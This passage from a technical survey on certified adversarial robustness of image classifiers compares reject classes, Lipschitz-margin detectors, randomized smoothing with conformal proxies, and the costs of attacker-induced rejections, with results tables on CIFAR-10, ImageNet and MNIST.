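where μ sets the size of the penalty and γ the minimum contribution. A class that contributes less than the minimum raises the loss. With this penalty, the CIFAR-10 results hardly changed between four and 20 reject classes, so a developer no longer has to search for the best number.

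### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table shows results for larger networks, converted from error rates. "Verified" is the share of test images for which the verifier proved the condition. β-CROWN is a tighter verifier that splits uncertain ReLUs into cases, which makes it too slow to use in training.

| ℓ∞ radius | Reject classes | Verifier | Clean accuracy | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | none | IBP | 49.5% | 31.6% |
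| 8/255 | one | IBP | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| 8/255 | several | IBP | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | several | β-CROWN | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| 16/255 | none | IBP | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| 16/255 | one | IBP | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | several | IBP | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| 16/255 | several | β-CROWN | 33.8% | 37.2% |

At the smaller radius, adding one reject class raises the verified share by about five points and lowers clean accuracy by about five points. At the larger radius it improves both. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved for a two-class problem that a classifier with an abstain option can gain robustness only by losing performance on unperturbed inputs, however one chooses the rejection region. The gain at 16/255 is consistent with this, because the table compares separately trained networks, and the one without a reject class was evidently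 far from the best possible trade-off. Tramèr found that the verified share of the network with one reject class is about what an ordinary certified classifier achieves at half the radius.

Baharlouei and colleagues report a gain of more than five points on CIFAR-10 from using several reject classes instead of one. When both networks are checked with the same verifier, the gain is 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255. The rest comes from switching to β-CROWN, a verifier that might also have certified more images for the network with one reject class.

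The verified share can exceed the clean accuracy, as it does in the last two rows, because the condition accepts ⊥ everywhere in the ball, including at the unperturbed image. In the last row, at least 3.4% of the test images count as verified even though the network rejects them without any perturbation. A network that rejected every image would have a verified share of 100%. Tramèr's robust accuracy with detection requires a correct answer on the clean image, so the network in the last row cannot score above its clean accuracy of 33.8% on that measure.

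At 8/255, PGD succeeded against the network with several reject classes on 60.3% of images, although β-CROWN had left only 57.6% unproved. Both figures cannot be right for the same network, because an attack cannot succeed on an image for which a sound verifier has ruled it out. The clean errors reported for the two tests differ slightly, at 56.4% and 56.7%, so the tests may have used different networks. On MNIST, at the large ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, PGD succeeded on 3.9% of images, compared with 6.7% for a plain IBP network, but the error on clean images rose from 2.3% to 5.0%. These clean errors include both rejections and wrong labels.

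### Checking the guarantee without the true label

The condition for the added class depends on the correct label y. Researchers can evaluate it on a labelled test set, but a deployed network cannot, so it returns its top class without any proof about the input. A GloRo Net's test uses only the predicted class, so the network can run it on every input and answer only when the input passes.

The guarantees also cover different inputs. An attacker who starts from a verified test image cannot obtain a wrong class, but this guarantee does not extend to other images. A GloRo Net that certifies at ε/2 has a rejected strip at least ε wide between any two classes everywhere in the input space. A learned reject class may cover such a strip near the training images but leave two classes touching elsewhere.

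A deployer could narrow the difference by running the verifier on each input z with the predicted class c in place of y. The classifier would then answer c only if every input within ε of z gets c or ⊥. This makes it globally robust at ε. If z and another input within ε of it both pass, the check at z means that the network gives the other input c or ⊥. It can't be ⊥, because that input passed too, so both answers are c. The check takes little computation with IBP, which needs only two passes through the network and a small optimisation. But it would reject many images. At 8/255, the one-class network could answer at most 36.4% of the test images correctly, because each of those images must also meet the original condition.

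### From a bounded margin to certified detection

Joint training is impractical for someone who wants to keep an existing classifier. In October 2026, Rui Zhang, Youwen Zhu and colleagues published *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, which instead adds a detector that accepts or rejects the classifier's answer.

Suppose an attack of size at most ε moves x to x̂ and changes the class from y to j. Let q be the margin. At x, class y leads class j by at least q(x), and at x̂, class j leads class y by at least q(x̂). The difference f_j − f_y has therefore risen by at least q(x) + q(x̂). If L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole score vector in the ℓ2 norm, the rise is at most √2·L·ε, so

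q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x).

The detector has no access to q(x), but a margin is never negative, so rejecting every input with a margin of at most √2·L·ε catches all successful attacks within the radius. For L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the detector rejects inputs with margins up to 0.71.

This is the Lipschitz margin test at the full radius ε, and it detects attacks in the same way as the certificate of Wong and Kolter. Rui Zhang and colleagues applied the exact rule to SortNet, a network with Lipschitz constant 1. They compared it with a rule that rejects an image if SortNet's own certified radius is below ε, and with two approximate detectors, D_Adv and D_lc, which estimate L. The table gives false-positive rates, meaning the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each one rejects:

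| ε (ℓ2) | SortNet's certified radius | Exact rule | D_Adv | D_lc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 10.5% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 31.5% | 21.3% | 25.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 35.3% | 40.7% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 59.0% | 63.5% |

The first two rules should give identical results, because the certified radius is q/(√2·L), which is below ε exactly when q is below √2·L·ε. The improvement must come from a difference in the networks or the calculation, not from the theorem. The exact rule's rate at ε = 0.5 is nearly the same as the other rule's at 0.3, as if radius were on a different scale in each. The paper's discussion also lists the fully certified detector's false positive rate at ε = 0.5 as 35–41%, but those are the approximate detectors' rates. The exact rule's rate is 58.5%.

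### Estimating the constant with an attack

For a standard network, any provable bound on L is so large that the exact rule would reject everything. D_Adv replaces L with a local estimate. Starting from the input z, it runs a ten-step gradient attack that tries to change the predicted class while staying within ε of z. Call the result z′. Both margins below refer to the class predicted at z, so q(z′) is negative if the attack has changed the class. The estimate is

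L′ = [q(z) − q(z′)] / (√2·ε),

and D_Adv rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε. (The published formula divides by the larger of ε and the distance from z to z′, but the attack never goes further than ε.)

By the definition of L′, the right-hand side of the rule is q(z) − q(z′), so the test reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. D_Adv rejects an input if its own attack changes the class or produces a tie, and accepts it otherwise. This explains the high detection rates, because if an attacker has moved x to z, then x is a point within ε of z with a different class. A perfect search would always find such a point, though a ten-step search can miss it. Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier uses a similar but exhaustive search.

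D_lc adds a second point, the local centroid z̃, which it reaches by ten steps in the direction that increases the margin. The idea is that an attacked input lies near the decision boundary and so tends to be far from its centroid. With a constant L′ estimated from z̃ and z′, D_lc rejects z if

‖z̃ − z‖ ≥ [q(z̃) + q(z′)] / (√2·L′) − ε.

By the triangle inequality, this condition holds whenever the attack changes the class. Given the same z′, D_lc therefore rejects everything D_Adv rejects, and possibly more.

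### Detection rates and false positives

Rui Zhang and colleagues tested both detectors on an ordinary VGG16 network for CIFAR-10. They used about 500 successful attacks at each radius. An attack counts as certified if the detector rejects it and the estimated constant is large enough for the theorem to apply.

| ε (ℓ2) | Clean images rejected, D_Adv | Clean images rejected, D_lc | Attacks certified, D_Adv | Attacks certified, D_lc |
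|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 15.6% | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 29.9% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 75.8% | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 82.6% | 78.8% |

In this test, both detectors rejected every attack. Other attacks did slightly better. At ε = 0.05, D_Adv missed 1.2% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, which optimise each change individually. The abstract gives the certified share as 62–82%, close to the range in the table.

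The false-positive rates limit the detectors' use on this network. At ε = 0.5, D_lc accepts only 6.4% of clean images. On a VGG16 adversarially trained with ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, D_lc's false-positive rate at that radius fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, while it still detected 99.6% of attacks. This improvement follows from the simplified rule, because adversarial training makes the network harder to attack, so the detector's own attack changes the class of fewer clean images. However, adversarial training requires retraining the classifier, which the method was supposed to avoid, and the false-positive rate does not include any accuracy lost in retraining.

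The trade-off on the standard VGG16 is worse for attacks in the ℓ∞ norm. At a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the smaller radius that Baharlouei and colleagues used, D_lc detected all attacks but rejected 90.5% of clean images.

On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 with D_lc rejected 9.4% of clean images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 53.5% at 1.0. A vision transformer with D_lc rejected 3.6% and 26.6%. D_lc detected at least 98.8% of attacks in all these tests. A²D, a detector that measures how much change an attack needs to alter the class, caught 89.5% of attacks on the transformer at radius 0.1 and rejected 11.2% of clean images.

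The low false-positive rates on ImageNet may be partly due to weak attacks. At radius 0.5, the gradient attack that produced the test examples changed the ResNet-50's predicted class on 23.8% of images, while a stronger attack changed it on 46.6%. D_Adv uses a ten-step version of the weaker attack and rejected 34.4% of clean images. It would probably reject more of them with a better search.

The detectors are also much slower than a Lipschitz test. D_Adv took about 0.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and D_lc about 0.15 seconds. D_Adv would therefore need about 12 minutes for the 10,000 test images. A GloRo Net certified them in 0.4 seconds, though on different hardware.

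### What the certified rates mean for a deployer

A deployer cannot check whether the certificate applies to a particular input. For D_Adv, the condition is

L′ ≥ [q(x) + q(x̂)] / (√2·‖x̂ − x‖),

which contains the clean image x, its margin and the size of the attack. The experimenters know all three because they made the attacks themselves. A deployer has only x̂. The condition for D_lc also contains x. With x at hand, a deployer would not need a detector at all, since comparing the classes of x and x̂ would reveal the attack.

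The condition also gives no guarantee about accepted inputs, which is what the deployer needs. When the condition holds, the theorem proves that the detector rejects x̂, but running the detector already shows this. The certified rate does not provide the guarantee either, because it measures results on a particular set of attacks, whereas a GloRo Net's certificate covers every change within the radius.

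A different attack can change this statistic sharply. Rui Zhang and colleagues designed one that makes the margin of the wrong class as large as possible. On the CIFAR-10 VGG16, the detectors still rejected every successful attack, but the certified share fell to between 3% and 24% for D_Adv and between 5% and 30.5% for D_lc. The rejection and certification rates can differ because D_Adv rejects an input as soon as its search changes the class, while certification requires the search to reach a point where the predicted class trails by at least q(x), the margin of the original image.

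On ImageNet, this attack also sometimes evaded the detectors. At radius 0.1, D_Adv missed 12.6% of the successful attacks, while D_lc missed at most 2.8% at any radius. Undetected attacks succeeded on at most 2.8% of all images with D_Adv and 0.9% with D_lc. An attacker could search directly for inputs from which the detector's ten steps fail to find a different class, rather than for a large wrong-class margin, which only makes such failures more likely.

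Running several searches and keeping the largest estimate of L can raise the certified share. Under the margin attack on CIFAR-10, this restored the share to at least 96.5% for D_Adv and 67.5% for D_lc. It also made the detectors roughly 2 to 2.5 times slower and raised false positives by up to 7.3 points in the standard tests. Several searches still do not give a proven upper bound on L, so the deployer has no certificate for an individual answer.

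### Guarantees about flagged inputs

Rui Zhang and colleagues contrast their guarantee with one that Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, the earlier method certifies that a flagged input is adversarial, but it may miss attacks. The exact Lipschitz rule instead certifies that an input it does not flag is not a successful attack within the radius, but it may flag harmless inputs.

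The first guarantee suits a service where turning away a legitimate user is the worse error, and the second suits one where acting on an altered input is worse. No detector can give both guarantees if two possible clean inputs lie within ε of each other and the classifier assigns them different classes. Each input is then a successful attack on the other, so the detector would have to leave it unflagged to meet the first guarantee and flag it to meet the second.

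In the comparison by Rui Zhang and colleagues, the earlier method flagged 1.1% to 6.4% of clean images, so its certificate evidently did not cover every test image. On CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks at a radius of 0.02, the earlier method's looser setting caught 70.3% of attacks with 6.4% false positives, while D_lc caught all of them with 6.0%. At a radius of 0.01, the earlier method caught 24.3% of attacks, and D_lc again caught all of them, with 3.0% false positives.

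## Statistical certificates: guarantees that hold with high probability or on average

Unlike detectors added to an existing classifier, randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about an accepted answer. It also works with any existing classifier, because it only runs the classifier on noisy copies of the input. Each certificate takes thousands of runs and has a small chance of being false. A 2026 method cuts the certification step to a single run, but it limits only the average rate of false approvals.

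### The vote and the radius

Smoothing takes a majority vote over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the prediction stays the same for every change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below

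R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. They also proved that these two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly weaker formula is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a probability of 80% gives a radius of 0.42, and 95% gives 0.82.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifying program estimates it. It guesses the top class from about 100 noisy copies of the input, then counts how often the network predicts that class on a new, much larger batch. It uses this count to compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence, and puts the bound into the formula.

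### Two reasons to abstain

Suppose σ = 0.5, the deployer requires a radius of 0.5, and the larger batch has 1,000 copies:

| Votes for the top class | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.47 | none | Abstains: too few votes |
| 800 | 0.76 | 0.35 | Abstains: radius too small |
| 950 | 0.92 | 0.72 | Answers |

With 520 votes, the program cannot rule out that the class's probability is below half, so it cannot name a winner with confidence. If the class kept its 52% share over 100,000 copies, the lower bound would rise to 51.5%, enough to name it the winner, but the radius would be only 0.02, still far too small. With 800 votes, the winner is clear, but even unlimited copies would raise the radius only to 0.42.

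The number of copies also limits the radius. If the classifier assigns all n copies to the same class, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. The largest possible radius is therefore about 1.5σ for 100 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000.

Cohen and colleagues also give a procedure that needs less computation and predicts a class without certifying a radius. It compares the two highest vote counts and abstains if chance could explain the lead. It can return a class when the votes split 45%, 30% and 25%. The certifying procedure abstains in that case because its bound allows for all the remaining votes going to one rival class.

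*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports how many ImageNet images a smoothed ResNet-50 certifies at several radii, with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 copies per image. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Required radius | Certified | Certified and right | Right among certified (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 76% |
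| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 90% |

At radius 0, the program abstains on 21% of images, all for lack of votes. When it requires a radius of 0.5, it rejects another 24% because their radius is too small.

### How to count abstentions

Cohen and colleagues count an abstention as a failure. Their certified accuracy, like VRA, counts only right answers with a large enough certified radius. Leaving the abstentions out can reverse a comparison, as their results for the cheaper procedure on ImageNet show (σ = 0.25):

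| Noisy copies | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

More copies give more right answers but lower accuracy among the answered images. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 adds answers on 11% of the images, and about seven in every 11 of those answers are wrong. Close votes tend to occur where the smoothed classifier is mistaken, so abstaining on them removes errors. In the table of radii, too, certified accuracy falls from 60% to 41% while accuracy among certified images rises from 76% to 90%. Selective accuracy therefore means little unless it is reported with coverage.

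*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses smoothing to hide details of an input from someone who sees only the predicted label. The researchers handled abstentions differently across their experiments. When they measured certified radii, they reported abstentions separately, because dropping them would overstate the guarantee. When they increased the noise tenfold, abstentions rose from 0.09% to 8.12% with 1,000 noisy copies of each input, and from 0.03% to 3.63% with 5,000. When they tested attacks that try to reconstruct training images, they made the model answer every query. Otherwise an attack could fail only because the model abstained, which would make the defence look better than it was.

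### A guarantee for each input

The 99.9% confidence applies to each input separately. For any image, even one chosen by an attacker, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This chance comes only from the noise that the program draws, which the attacker cannot choose. Over a million inputs, the program would issue at most 1,000 false certificates on average. If an attacker can resubmit an image, the program draws fresh noise each time, so repeated attempts can eventually produce a false certificate.

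A deterministic Lipschitz certificate has no such failure rate, but smoothing can achieve a much lower rate with only a slightly smaller certified radius. With 100,000 noisy copies of the input, reducing the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The midpoint argument for global robustness also applies to smoothing, unless one of the two certificates is false.

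The main drawback is computation time. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image on one graphics card.

### Conformal risk control

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this cost by replacing the guarantee for each input with one for the average input. They rely on conformal risk control, a statistical method for setting a threshold λ from examples. Each example has a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as λ rises. Given n examples and a target α, the method picks the smallest λ for which

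(1 + total loss on the n examples) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next input as if it had the largest possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next input is at most α if the examples and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. With 500 examples, a loss of either 0 or 1, and a target of 5%, the method allows up to 24 of the examples to have a loss of 1.

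As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this expectation is an average over both the examples and the next input, so the true rate may exceed α for a particular set of examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee instead limits the probability of drawing a set of examples for which its bound fails to a level the user chooses.

### Proxy certificates step by step

The proxy is a cheap test that stands in for the full smoothing certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the model's score for the predicted class on a single noisy copy, and approve the prediction if the score exceeds λ. They set λ as follows:

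1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the source that the deployed model will face. They used between 200 and 500.
2. Run the full certificate on each of them once.
3. Add noise to each input once and record the score.
4. For a given λ, count the inputs that the proxy approves although the full certificate failed. Only these can lead to a false approval, because no permitted attack can flip the prediction at a certified input.
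5. Choose the smallest λ that keeps this count within the limit set by conformal risk control.

At test time, the model labels each input by majority vote over 50 noisy copies, and the proxy scores one more copy. If the score is at most λ, the model abstains.

One difficulty is that the calibration inputs are clean, whereas an attacker may have altered the input that arrives. The attack could raise its score as well as flip its label. Smoothing limits this effect too. If a noisy copy of the clean input passes the threshold with probability p, an attack of size r can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter target,

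α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%, so 500 calibration inputs may include at most 12 uncertified approvals instead of 24. The upper limit is a concave function of p, so its average over many inputs is never more than its value at the average p, and one correction to the average is enough.

The result is a bound on a joint event. For any attack of size at most r on each input,

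Pr[the label has flipped and the proxy approves] ≤ α.

The full certificate can itself fail, which raises the total from 5% to at most 5.1% in their experiments.

The stricter target limits the radius. At r = 0.5 the target is only 0.41%, so calibration needs at least 244 inputs before the proxy can approve anything. At r = 0.75 it falls to 0.083%, which requires about 1,200 inputs, and this is why the proxy approved nothing at that radius. A version that uses more compute estimates each calibration input's pass probability from 20,000 noisy copies and avoids most of this loss. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, it approved 39% of images at r = 0.75, compared with 60% for full smoothing.

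### Standalone and fallback use on ImageNet

A deployer can let the proxy decide alone or run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. The table gives the results for the ResNet-50 at radius 0.14 with a 5% bound. Zargarbashi and colleagues count the runs required both with and without the 50 that produce the label.

| Method | Approved | Approved without a full certificate | Runs to certify | Runs including the label |
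|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.06% | none | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate | 72.35% | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

Used alone, the proxy cuts computation by a factor of 1,950 for certification and by a factor of 39 for the whole prediction. The proxy and the full certificate both approve about 54% of images, and the proxy misses another 16% that the full certificate would approve. A variant that takes the label and the score from the same noisy copy needs only one run, but its guarantee applies to a randomised label.

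With fallback, the model approves 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% under full smoothing. The difference is exactly the 2.29% that the proxy approved without a full certificate, so fallback certifies no additional images. It saves computation but loses the guarantee for each input. The saving is also uncertain. The figure of 779 runs is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of images, but if it approves 56.11%, it rejects 43.9%, which would take about 857 runs. The proxy rejects more images at larger radii, and at a radius of 0.5 full smoothing takes only 1.3 times as much computation as fallback.

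The proxy alone approved and correctly classified 48.5% of the images. The best Lipschitz network reached 41.2% at about the same radius, but with a deterministic guarantee for each input and a single run.

The proxy approves far fewer images when the bound is stricter. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, full smoothing certified 70.7% of images. The proxy approved 59.8% with a 10% bound, 47.3% with a 5% bound and 29.6% with a 2% bound.

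### What the bound means for approved inputs

Someone acting on an approved answer wants to know how often approved answers have flipped. The 5% bound is a share of all inputs, including those that the model rejects. Dividing by the approval rate gives

Pr[flipped, given approval] = Pr[flipped and approved] / Pr[approved] ≤ α / (approval rate).

At an approval rate of 56%, up to 0.05/0.56, or about 9%, of approved answers could have flipped. If an attack lowers the approval rate, the limit rises:

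| Approval rate | Flipped answers the 5% bound allows among approvals |
|---|---|
| 56% | 8.9% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

Measured rates were much lower. The proxy approved 56.11% of the clean ImageNet images, and 2.29% of the images were approved without a full certificate, which is 4.1% of approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to fool smoothed classifiers. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved 10.5% of the attacked images, compared with 17.0% of clean images in a separate run. False approvals made up 0.09% of all attacked images, or about 1% of approvals, while the bound would have allowed 48% of approvals to be false. An attack aimed at the proxy's score as well as the label might cause more false approvals.

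Bounding the error rate among answered inputs directly is harder, because this rate can rise as the threshold rises. Suppose the model answers three inputs with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and only the last answer is wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.65 and then to 0.75 increases the error rate from 33% to 50% and then to 100%. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) notes that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly for non-monotonic losses like this one.

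He proves a separate result for selective classification. If the threshold is the smallest one that keeps the error among accepted examples at or below α, the error among future answers exceeds α by at most

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / ((n + 1) · coverage).

K is the largest number of places the threshold can move in the sorted list of scores when one example is removed. The printed corollary omits the coverage, but the derivation requires it. With 999 examples, α = 5%, an average K of 2 and 56% coverage, the excess is about 0.7 points. K tends to be small when the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. This result needs labelled examples and does not cover attacked inputs. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also targets the risk among accepted inputs, using one threshold to decide which inputs to accept and another to decide how many labels to return.

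### What an average guarantee leaves out

The proxy's bound gives no guarantee for any single input. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the proxy falsely approved about 10% of images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.1% of the top-scoring tenth, but a deployer sees the same approval for both groups.

The guarantee also does not apply to individual classes or subgroups. In the same setting, 5.95% of all approvals lacked a full certificate, but the share was 3.8% for ships and about 12% for cats and deer. Setting a separate threshold for each class would address this but would require more calibration inputs.

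The false-approval rate also varies with the calibration set. With 50 calibration images, it had a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. With 500 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. In one ImageNet experiment, the measured rate was 5.8%, above the 5% target. This is consistent with a guarantee that holds on average.

The bound also fails if the clean inputs no longer come from the calibration source. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent unlabelled inputs, which works for gradual change but not against an attacker who picks the starting images. The attacker can search for an image that the proxy approves after its label has flipped, then submit variants of it repeatedly. Because the bound is an average over ordinary inputs, it does not limit how often this succeeds, whereas full smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate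 to 0.1% per submission even for images the attacker has chosen. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore recommend the proxy where occasional false approvals are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

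## Attack studies: what rejection costs when an adversary can cause it

Robust risk with detection does not count rejecting a perturbed input as an error, however small the perturbation. In use, every rejected input needs a fallback. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* suggests human review for content moderation, a second factor for biometric login and a safe stop for self-driving vehicles. These fallbacks cause delay or expense, which may be what an attacker wants. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) follows the US standards agency NIST in separating attacks on integrity, which change a model's output, from attacks on availability, which make the model less useful. A certified classifier protects its integrity by rejecting inputs, so an attacker who can cause rejections can reduce its availability.

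*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) showed that a poor classifier can look good when rejections carry no penalty. The paper tested CCAT, which trains a network to give attacked images low confidence so that a threshold rejects them. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, CCAT rejected under 2% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test images, it also rejected at least one version with no pixel changed by more than 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels.

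### A price for each rejection

Chen and colleagues give each rejection a cost ℓ(r) between 0 and 1, where r is the distance from the clean input. The cost never rises with r, since a classifier should be able to label a barely altered image, while rejection may be the best option for a heavily altered one. They use two kinds of cost function:

step: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

ramp: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

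A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. For each test input, the attacker picks the perturbation within ε that gives the highest loss, and the total robust loss is the average of these losses. The step function gives Tramèr's robust risk with detection when α₀ = 0, and the ordinary robust risk when α₀ = 1, because every rejection then counts as an error.

A developer may not know how much harm rejections will do in use. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve, s(α), the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause either a wrong answer within ε or a rejection within αε. The step loss is s(α₀), and the ramp loss is a weighted average of the curve, t∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹ dα.

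The choice of cost function can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose an attacker can make model A answer wrongly on 10 of 100 images and reject another 30, but only by using at least half the permitted radius. Model B never rejects, and the attacker can make it answer wrongly on 20 images.

| Cost of a rejection at half the radius | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (step, α₀ = 0) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
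| 0.25 (ramp, t = 2) | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (ramp, t = 1) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 (step, α₀ = 1) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Model A is better as long as each of these rejections costs less than a third of a wrong answer.

The same thing happened in the MNIST tests of Chen and colleagues, at a radius of 0.3. One classifier rejected inputs near its decision boundary, and the other rejected inputs with low confidence:

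| Cost function | Rejects near the boundary | Rejects at low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Step, α₀ = 0 | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.059 | 0.065 |
| Ramp, t = 3 | 0.080 | 0.068 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.295 | 0.095 |

### How much a reject option can gain when rejections cost something

Take any classifier f* that always answers, and let f_δ reject every input within δε of its decision boundary. Chen and colleagues proved that

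s(α) for f_δ ≤ robust risk of f* at radius ε′, where ε′ = max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε).

To cause a rejection with a change of at most αε, the attacker has to bring the input within δε of the boundary, so the input must have started within (α + δ)ε of it. To cause a wrong answer with a change of at most ε, the attacker has to push the input across the boundary and δε beyond it, so the input must have started within (1 − δ)ε. If the input started further away than both distances, neither attack works. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but this argument works for any number. They give an example in which no classifier can do better than the bound.

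The best choice of δ is (1 − α)/2, which makes the two distances equal and gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If rejecting a perturbed input never counts as an error, α is 0 and ε′ is ε/2, as in Tramèr's theorem. If rejections count as errors up to half the radius, ε′ is 0.75ε, so the reject option extends the radius by a third instead of doubling it. If they count as errors up to the full radius, ε′ equals ε and the guarantee is no better than without a reject option.

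For example, suppose f* classifies every clean input correctly and all of them lie more than 0.75ε from its boundary. With δ = 0.25, the new classifier still answers correctly after any change of up to 0.5ε. For larger changes, up to ε, it either answers correctly or rejects the input. Its loss is zero for every step function with α₀ up to 0.5, whereas an attack can make f* misclassify every input between 0.75ε and ε from the boundary.

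### Consistency-based rejection on CIFAR-10

Finding the exact distance to the boundary takes too much computation, so Chen and colleagues approximate f_δ with a rule they call consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). Like the detector D_Adv, CPR attacks each incoming image and rejects it if the attack changes the predicted class, but it searches a smaller area, set by a consistency radius. On CIFAR-10, they set this radius to 0.0055, about 18% of the attack radius of 8/255, so that CPR would reject about 5% of the clean images the classifier gets right. CPR gives no certificate either, and it needs ten gradient steps for every prediction.

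Chen and colleagues designed two kinds of attack to estimate the curve s(α). The first tries to cause a rejection by lowering the classifier's confidence or finding an image whose class changes during CPR's search. The second tries to cause an accepted wrong answer by finding an image that gets the same wrong class before and after the search. The search has no usable gradient, so the attacks compute gradients as if its output equaled its input. The researchers ran several attacks on each image and counted a failure if any succeeded.

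Measured robustness drops sharply when an attack targets the rejection rule. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's robust accuracy with detection was 43.7% under the attack from its original evaluation and 27.7% under one that targets the rejection rule. With perturbations of up to 16/255, it fell from 38.2% to 8.8%.

The table gives total robust losses on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The first row is calculated from the reported robust accuracy of the same adversarially trained network without a reject option.

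| Method | Clean images rejected | Step, α₀ = 0 | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp, t = 2 | Step, α₀ = 0, at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.892 |
| Same, with a confidence threshold | 13.0% | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.895 |
| Same, with CPR | 9.6% | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.829 |
| Added reject class, trained on attacks | 2.1% | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 |
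| CCAT | 9.1% | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.912 |

CPR has the lowest loss in every column, but attacks on it still succeed for 43% of images at a radius of 8/255 and for 83% at twice that radius. CCAT's loss rises to 1 once rejecting an image perturbed by up to 5% of the radius counts as an error. At 8/255, 5% of the radius is less than half a brightness level, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can store.

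CPR's advantage disappears if every rejection counts as an error. When rejections of images perturbed by up to the full radius were counted this way, one of the attacks left CPR with right answers on at most 44.4% of images, compared with 47.6% for the same network without a reject option. From these figures, CPR is worthwhile only if rejecting a perturbed image is less than about three quarters as bad as giving a wrong answer.

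### Why rejection is easier to cause than error

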